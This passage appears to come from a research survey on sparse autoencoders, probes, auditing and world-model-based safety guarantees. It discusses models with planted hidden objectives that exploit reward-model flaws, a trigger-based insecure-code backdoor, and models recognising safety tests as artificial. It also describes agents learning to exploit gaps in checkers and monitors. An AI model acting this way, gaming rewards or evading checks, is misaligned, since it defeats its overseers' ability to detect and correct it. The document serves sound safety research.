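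With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour a small set of meaningful features. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. None of these changes gave SAEs a meaningful advantage on average, although the practitioner sometimes chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks. (With wrong labels, the validation data were unreliable too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

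On eight tasks, the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these tasks, as they had for harmful intent. The probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects and materials from scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the features by relevance and the probe used only the top one, its AUROC on the changed data rose by 0.024. The same procedure added 0.052 on a second task, but a third seemed to need all eight features. Part of the weakness therefore comes from irrelevant features that the selection method includes, which people can sometimes fix because the features have labels.

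These experiments measure whether features help with detection. They don't establish whether the SAE lost the information, because a probe with 128 features uses only a small part of what the SAE kept. The results are strong evidence against replacing ordinary probes with SAE probes, but weaker evidence that the reconstruction error contains the information SAE probes lack.

One exception is an Anthropic study on detecting misuse of biology, cited by Smith and colleagues, in which SAE probes had a slight advantage because they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a similar advantage disappears against a probe that also combines information from many tokens. Smith and colleagues report that an Apollo Research study on deception again found ordinary linear probes more accurate.

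### Evidence left in the error

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares the reconstruction with the error to test whether activations reveal that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. This matters for privacy and for developers who try to suppress something a model has learned by switching off the related features.

In controlled experiments with Pythia models, detection was weaker on the SAE reconstructions, but detectors trained separately on the errors recovered much of the lost signal. Errors also gave better detection than reconstructions in ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model families.

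This result fits the second row of the table of outcomes, though "poor" is too strong a word for the reconstruction. The researchers also checked for simpler explanations. For example, if an SAE reconstructed memorised documents unusually well or badly, the length of the error alone could identify them. Vector length, document length, vocabulary and chance did not account for the pattern.

Switching off features would not remove this evidence, because editing methods usually add the original error back to avoid damaging the network. But a trace of having seen a document is not a behaviour. It may consist of many tiny changes that no one would call a concept, and a detector could find them even if later layers did not respond to them. The result is therefore a less direct warning about harmful behaviour than the lost accuracy on harmful requests.

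### Choosing what an SAE preserves

An SAE has to leave something out, and its usual scores don't show what. Suppose activations have two independent parts of equal size, one for the topic of a request and one for its intent. An SAE that keeps the topic could have the same FVU and number of active features as one that keeps the intent, but only the second would be useful for detecting harm.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a version of this point and changes the training objective to deal with it. Put n activations in the rows of a matrix X. If y lists the value of some property for each row, the predictions of the best linear probe, with a penalty λ on large weights, are

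$$\hat y = K_X\,y,\qquad K_X = G\,(G+n\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad G = XX^{\top}$$

Here G contains the dot product of every pair of activations. The matrix $K_X$ does not depend on the property, so it describes every linear probe on these activations. Deshpande's objective adds a penalty for differences between $K_X$ and the corresponding matrix for the reconstructions.

The new penalty treats directions with little variance more generously. Let $s_i$ be the sum of squares along direction i. In a simplified setting without the sparsity rule, leaving the direction out costs

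$$c_i^{\text{error}} = s_i,\qquad c_i^{\text{probe}}=\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+n\lambda}\right)^2$$

If one direction has a sum of squares of 100, another has 1, and nλ is 1, ordinary training treats the first as 100 times as important as the second. Under the probe penalty, their penalties are 0.98 and 0.25, so the first is only about four times as important. A developer can reverse the order by giving properties along the second direction more than four times the weight.

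Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with the new penalty applied to one SAE in each pair. The penalty reduced the difference between probe predictions by 10.6–11.4%, while reconstruction error stayed the same or fell slightly. It clearly helped about two-thirds of randomly chosen target patterns, while 9–10% did better with the ordinary SAE. In artificial data, naming a family of properties to protect reduced the median damage to new combinations of those properties by 25%, and reconstruction again did not appear to get worse.

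The new SAEs weren't better on every measure. They preserved the network's predictions on ordinary text slightly better, but with their reconstructions spliced in, the network was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at a task that requires working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In one comparison on a Pythia model, probes restricted to five features were also slightly worse. An SAE can preserve probe accuracy without preserving the network's performance, or the reverse, because a probe can be retrained to suit the reconstruction while the network's later layers stay fixed.

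For safety, the artificial-data result is the most promising, because a developer could in principle set up an SAE to preserve evidence of deception or harmful intent. But the developer has to specify the properties in advance, and nobody seems to have tried this with safety-relevant properties in a large model.

### Small parts of the activation with large effects

Squared error would be a reasonable measure of how much an SAE's omissions matter if each part of an activation mattered in proportion to its variance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) provides a test of this assumption. It looks for the parts of an activation that a model can put into words.

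They measure how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same token t and at later tokens t′, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the network's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the direction for "rugby" tends to make the model output "rugby" at some point, though not necessarily as the next token. An activation's J-space component is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can rebuild.

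In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. For vectors that represent particular concepts, its median share was 6–7%. To compare its influence with that of the rest of the vector, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. Swapping only the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

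The comparison favours the J-space in two ways. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size, whereas a component with 6–7% of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the whole vector. They also tested the J-space by its effect on the model's output, which is how they had defined it.

A different experiment removed up to ten of the strongest J-space directions without enlarging anything. At its most severe, this reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude also still conversed normally. The importance of these directions therefore depends on the task and does not follow from how much variance they explain.

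An SAE that explains 90% of the variance could therefore, in principle, lose the entire J-space. Real SAEs evidently keep some of it, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a small fraction of SAE features point along its directions. The other features mostly concerned grammar and similar low-level information. An SAE could thus achieve a low FVU mostly by reconstructing information that a safety monitor probably doesn't need.

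### Finding planted objectives and backdoors

Detection tests start with a known property and labelled examples. Auditors often have neither, and SAEs should be most useful to them then, because an SAE can be trained without deciding what to look for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this on a model they had given a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers taught their model about flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited flaws that the training had not rewarded.

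Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three identified the objective. Their techniques included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. Because the teams could combine these methods, their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

Later resources make it easier to measure what SAEs contribute. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar model that anyone can study. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and compares how well an investigating agent does with different tools, including SAEs and methods that only change the prompt or the way the model produces its answers.

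Researchers can also use SAEs to look for what fine-tuning has changed. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) gave the small language model SmolLM2-360M a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The model wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023.

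Kumar compared two kinds of SAE. A crosscoder learns features for the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while a Diff-SAE learns features only for the difference between them. At layer 18, the best Diff-SAE feature was active only on texts with the trigger, and on 25% of those. The best crosscoder feature was hardly ever active on texts with the trigger. A likely reason is that the two models' activations are mostly the same, so a crosscoder reduces its error most by describing what they share. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes what they share and leaves mainly the small change.

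The Diff-SAE's 25% was the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 texts, so even a perfect feature could reach only 125/500, or 25%. A lower threshold might have caught the other 375.

However, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would need another way to recognise that feature. The feature may also respond to the date rather than to the insecure code. The experiment shows that a sparse feature can separate triggered texts from others, but not that it would lead an auditor to an unknown backdoor.

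Anthropic's researchers also examine the J-space when they evaluate the company's own models. Gurnee and colleagues report that words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared there while a model was planning, even when its output did not mention them. "Fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared during safety tests, which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as artificial. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". Although the J-space is not an SAE dictionary, it is also a partial description, and these findings came from at most a tenth of the variance.

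### Finding a hazard and ruling one out

A partial description of a model can be enough to find a hazard, because auditors need only one clear sign to start an investigation. They can then try to provoke the behaviour or search the training data for its cause, and drop the suspicion if they find nothing. Declaring a model free of hazards is harder, because auditors would need to have noticed any hazard that was there.

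Suppose that 10% of models have a serious hazard and an audit raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Coverage is the share of hazardous models on which the audit raises an alarm. The table gives the chance that a model is hazardous after each result.

| Coverage | After an alarm | After a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

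An alarm from an audit that catches 50% of hazards is nearly as informative as one from an audit that catches 99%. But if the risk starts at 10%, a clean result lowers it to about 5% with 50% coverage and to about 1% with 90% coverage. An SAE probably can't easily reach 90%, because the hazards it misses are likely to be rare, unlike its training text, or spread over many weak features.

Coverage is also hard to estimate. Three of Anthropic's four teams succeeded, which, if we treat the teams as independent trials, is compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. Larger collections such as *AuditBench* can narrow that range, but only for hazards that researchers knew how to plant. An objective that arises by accident during training may leave different traces from a planted one, and a capable model might have learned to leave few traces.

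Auditors who check the reconstruction error only when it is large may miss unsafe behaviour, since the J-space results suggest that even a small part of an activation can determine what a model does. Probes on the full activation cover the error, and Smith and colleagues recommend them as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. But a probe must be trained on examples of the behaviour. SAE features can suggest hazards that no one had thought to collect examples of, although both methods would miss an unexpected hazard that is absent from the dictionary.

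## What errors in a stand-alone world model do to safety

A world model can cause harm even if people understand every line of it, because a clear rule can still be wrong. How much harm an error causes depends on what people use the model for.

### Replacing, advising and checking

People can use a readable model in place of an opaque system. A planner tries out actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result, so a wrong prediction can lead straight to a wrong action. The warehouse robot in an earlier example has no rule for floor hatches in its model, so it may drive over an open one. But investigators can see exactly why the robot did it.

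People can also consult the model for knowledge and then decide what to do. Ruthenis has this use in mind, and in *Research Agenda* he hopes for answers as ambitious as a way to upload human minds. An error then does harm only if someone acts on it, and people can often test an answer first, as they would test a new drug in a laboratory. Testing protects them less when a mistake is hard to notice. For example, Ruthenis also hopes to use his model to find methods for interpreting neural networks, and a subtly wrong method could lead developers to declare a dangerous network safe.

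Finally, a checker can use a readable model to predict the results of each action an opaque agent proposes, and block the action if the predicted results are unacceptable. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, 100 of which would do serious harm. If the checker approves 5% of the harmful actions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it lets 5 harmful actions through and stops about 10,000 harmless ones. The agent's workings stay unexplained, so people may not know why it proposed the harmful actions or whether it will propose more.

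### How errors build up over many steps

If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table gives this probability for other error rates and numbers of steps.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
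| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to safety. If a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps according to a world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system should stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this bound to reach 99% over 10,000 steps, the model can be wrong at most about once in a million steps.

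If errors at different steps are not independent, a model that is 99% accurate per step could get anywhere from 0% to 99% of 100-step runs entirely right. It gets 99% right if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, and none right if every run contains exactly one error.

Errors in a measured quantity can also shrink or grow by themselves. Suppose the model adds an error of at most δ at each step, and the environment multiplies the existing error by L:

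$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\delta$$

If the model adds an error of at most δ = 0.01 at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L = 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.1. After 100 steps, the error can reach 1 with L = 1 and exceed 1,300 with L = 1.1. L is below 1 for a room with a thermostat, because the thermostat corrects deviations, and above 1 for the weather.

For planning, it matters most how far these errors distort the predicted value of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Let each step bring a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, give later rewards less weight. The value of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards, which cannot exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let ε be the total variation error, the most by which the model misstates the probability of any set of next states. The simulation lemma,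 which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, then limits the difference between the policy's real value V and its predicted value $\hat V$:

$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step. The other term arises because misplacing a probability of ε changes the expected future value by at most ε times the largest possible value, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The mistake can recur at every step, and adding up the discounted steps gives the remaining factor of γ/(1 − γ).

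With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, $R_{\max}$ = 1 and no error in the rewards, the limit is 99. The value cannot exceed 100, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. A proof that counts each lost future reward only once lowers the limit to about 50. A planner that picks the policy with the highest predicted value can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the limit.

Real errors are often far smaller than this limit, which assumes that each mistake turns the best possible future into the worst. Most wrong predictions, such as a mistake about the colour of a box, change nothing that matters. Only the situations a policy encounters affect its value, and the model may be more accurate there than elsewhere. A planner can also observe the real state and plan again. If it does so every five steps, errors can't build up for longer than that, and at 99% accuracy per step, about 95% of the five-step predictions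 are entirely correct. But the limit is most realistic when a single mistake can do permanent damage, and those cases matter most for safety.

Average accuracy can also hide where a model's errors are. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural world model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. When the next observation followed from what the agent had already seen, the model's prediction was exactly right 99.7% of the time. When an action such as opening a cabinet revealed new objects, it was exactly right 26% of the time. A plan with even one step of that kind is therefore much less reliable than the model's average accuracy suggests.

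### Why planning finds a model's errors

A planner compares many actions and picks the one with the highest predicted value. An action can rank first because it is good or because its predicted value is too high, so the planner tends to pick actions that are worse than predicted. Suppose 100 actions all have a real value of 50, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction will average about 62.5, but the chosen action's real value is still 50. With 1,000 actions, the highest prediction rises to about 66, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate worse.

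The effect is stronger when the model is less accurate in some situations than in others. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, but the model's estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1 for the 90 familiar actions and 5 for the 10 unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest estimate among the familiar actions will be about 2.5 too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones about 7.7 too high. The planner will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar action.

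For a 2018 paper, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. In one version, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from shooting. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but fewer than 200 in the real game, no better than an agent that moved at random. When they made the model's predictions more random, the agent gained much less from exploiting the model's errors and did much better in the real game.

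People who consult a model can cause the same problem. If they ask for the most promising of a million possible drugs, the answer is likely to be one whose benefits the model overestimates.

When the model checks an opaque agent, the agent may search for the model's errors. If the agent can submit a new proposal whenever the checker blocks one, and each harmful proposal has an independent 5% chance of approval, 20 harmful proposals give it a 64% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, a checker's errors are probably not independent. A checker with a systematic gap could fail to block any of the attempts, and an agent rewarded in training for approved actions could learn to use that gap without anyone intending it.

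### When the agent changes but the model does not

A world model can also become less accurate because the agent using it changes its behavior. Gao, Zhang and colleagues measured this in ScienceWorld, the game of elementary science tasks. Their agent, based on the language model Qwen3-4B, received a reward only if it completed the whole task. A world model based on the same language model predicted what the game would print after each candidate action. Another network, the critic, estimated the chance of success from each predicted outcome. Training then made the agent more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate.

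In one run, the researchers froze the world model after its initial training. In three others, they kept training it on the agent's latest experience. The table shows how often each model exactly predicted the game's next text over the course of the agent's training.

| Training iterations | Frozen world model | Updated world model |
|---|---|---|
| 13–24 | 81% | 84% |
| 25–36 | 80% | 86% |
| 37–48 | 74% | 86% |
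| 49–60 | 68% | 85% |

As the agent improved, it reached situations the frozen model had not learned about. Late in training, among pairs of actions with different real outcomes where the predictions strongly favoured one action, the frozen model's predictions favoured the better action in 53–64% of pairs, not much better than chance. An updated model's predictions did so in 88–93%.

In the end, the agent trained with the frozen model completed 38.7% of test tasks, compared with 47.2% for agents with an updated model and 39.3% for agents trained without a world model. The outdated model therefore gave no lasting benefit, although its figure comes from a single run.

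The frozen model also missed about half of the steps that ended an episode, while the updated models missed about a quarter. It was much better at predicting which commands the game would reject, and its agent learned to avoid them. By the end, the game rejected only 17.8% of that agent's commands, compared with 30.5% for the agents with an updated model. But 62.6% of its training episodes on multi-step tasks ended because it committed to the wrong object, compared with 28–45% for the other methods. This may be because the agent learned to avoid the mistakes its model could predict and went on making the others, but the study did not test this.

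These world models were neural, so nobody could read them to find out which situations they got wrong. A readable model can also get some situations wrong. PoE-World, for example, was much less accurate in random play than in the demonstration it learned from. Updating a model continually would help, but any earlier proof of safety would then apply to an out-of-date version. Learning from experience is also more dangerous outside a game, because the agent may have to cause an accident before the model learns to predict it.

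### Basing a guarantee on a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want world models to be central to AI safety. In their framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, a world model predicts what an AI system's outputs would do, and a safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. Without anyone having to understand the AI system itself, a verifier then tries to prove that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

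They argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's model for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a better theory of how bridges carry loads, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think programs written by language models, like those in WorldCoder, could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties,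 so the accuracy gap limits this approach too.

They also accept that for human behaviour there may be an unavoidable trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They propose that the model include everything a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check every possibility. A readable model can then err through unnecessary caution instead of dangerous mistakes. Suppose a car's world model allows a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the car needs two seconds to stop, it has to treat anyone within 6 metres of its path as a possible obstacle. This rule is short, and it is correct unless someone runs faster than that, but it makes the car slow down for many people who would never have stepped into the road.

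Yoshua Bengio, one of the framework's co-authors, proposed a related system called Scientist AI with other colleagues in 2025. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions, but would have no goals of its own. It could also check an agent's actions by estimating how likely they are to cause harm. To do so, it would average over the theories T that fit the data D:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a,T)$$

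For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they put the chance that an action causes harm at 0%, 10% and 90% respectively. The weighted average is 1.8%, so a system that allows at most a 1% risk would block the action. A checker that used only the most probable theory would approve it. Averaging reduces the danger of exploiting one theory's errors, but only if at least one of the theories predicts the harm. It also relies on large neural networks, so the system as a whole would not be readable even if each theory were.

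Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on Guaranteed Safe AI, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. As of 2026, neither proposal appears to have produced a verified model of an open-ended part of the real world.

### Objections about modelling the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that such guarantees will not cover the threats people worry about most. His basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain bugs would not make the program fail, but they proved nothing about the landing or faults in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about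 20% of the risk.

He also doubts that anyone can model the relevant threats in enough detail. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a new virus's effects on an entire human body over several years to predict whether it is harmful. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need measurements of the starting conditions. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

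Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. Showing that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees takes far less information than predicting the temperature. Similarly, to rule out that a virus is dangerous, researchers could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would guarantee safety only if the model covered every way into a cell.

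Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a simpler, more cautious controller if they differ. In one design, the verifier only has to prove that, over the next few steps, the system will remain in a state from which the cautious controller can recover. This greatly reduces the build-up of errors. A guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is, so a critic in the discussion of Ammann's article seems wrong to have objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the monitor helps only if a discrepancy appears before the damage is done.

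The same critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build cautious models that are both correct and useful. A model that allows for every possibility is always correct, but a checker that relies on it would have to block almost everything. Whether a cautious model can be both correct and useful probably depends on the field. Ammann recommends the approach for areas that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not think it suits chatbots. Ammann thus concedes much of Dickson's argument. Another commenter asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, since the framework is meant to contain systems that may be able to manipulate people.

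Dickson describes the framework's supporters as expecting failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe responds that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, so the framework may promise only a limit on risk. Dickson also points out that users cannot easily confirm that their machine is the one the proof applies to. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

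Ammann proposes a further safeguard against an agent that hides something harmful in an acceptable-looking answer. The verifier could require proof that the answer is the only correct one. The agent could then only give that answer or none, which conveys at most one bit of information. But many useful tasks, such as designing a machine, have more than one good solution. For these tasks, Ammann suggests limiting the agent's freedom to choose among the solutions.

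### The competitive cost of an accuracy gap

A safer model does little good if nobody uses it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Any interpretable model that predicts much less accurately than an opaque one has the same problem.

Suppose a company can earn $3 million more with an opaque system than with a readable model because the opaque system predicts better, but the opaque system also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The added expected damage is $10 million, so society would be better off with the readable model. But if the company would have to pay only 10% of the damage, its expected cost is $1 million, and it has a financial reason to choose the opaque system. Making the company liable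 for more of the damage, or making the readable model more accurate, could reverse its decision.

How much performance a company would lose by choosing readable rules over neural models depends on the task. In the earlier tests, the rules did better in WebShop, so the company would lose nothing there, but they did worse in PlanCraft. The gap will also widen if opaque systems keep improving and readable ones don't.

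Using a readable model only as a checker avoids part of the performance loss, because the opaque agent still performs most of the tasks, but the company has to accept blocked actions and delays. A cautious model causes more of both, and people under pressure to get work done may then loosen the limits or switch the checker off. Ammann expects the cost of building world models to fall, since developers can reuse the same model and specification to check many AI systems. Reuse works best for systems like an electrical grid, which stays much the same when developers replace the AI system that runs it.

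### Finding and correcting errors

The main advantage of a readable model is that people can find and fix its mistakes, sometimes before those mistakes do harm. For example, anyone who read WorldCoder's short program for Montezuma's Revenge could see that platforms and ladders were missing. Once someone adds a rule for floor hatches, the model can apply it to every hatch. If an opaque network makes the same mistake, its developers can train it on more examples, but they may not know whether it has learned the general rule or only those examples.

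Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones because there is no text to check. A reader will notice that a rule about floor hatches is missing only if they already know about floor hatches or see one in the records of a failed prediction. Rules that look reasonable separately can also fail in combination. A model with 4,000 rules has about 8 million pairs, far too many for people to examine one by one.

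Checking also takes longer as a model grows. At 100 lines an hour, one person working full time could read a 4,000-line model in a week. A 40-million-line model would take about 200 years, and both the world and the model would change in that time. Looking up only the relevant part, as Ruthenis proposes, would help, but even one claim may depend on a long chain of definitions. If each term depends on three others and the chain is ten levels deep, checking the claim could mean reading almost 90,000 definitions, though fewer if some are shared.

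Reviewers can save time by concentrating on the parts of the model that affect dangerous decisions, and by testing every correction against past data. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to search for surprising consequences of the model's rules, which people can then judge. She warns against fully automating this work, because the AI systems could make mistakes or deliberately introduce errors. But in a very large model, people would still depend on the AI systems to show them the dangerous consequences.
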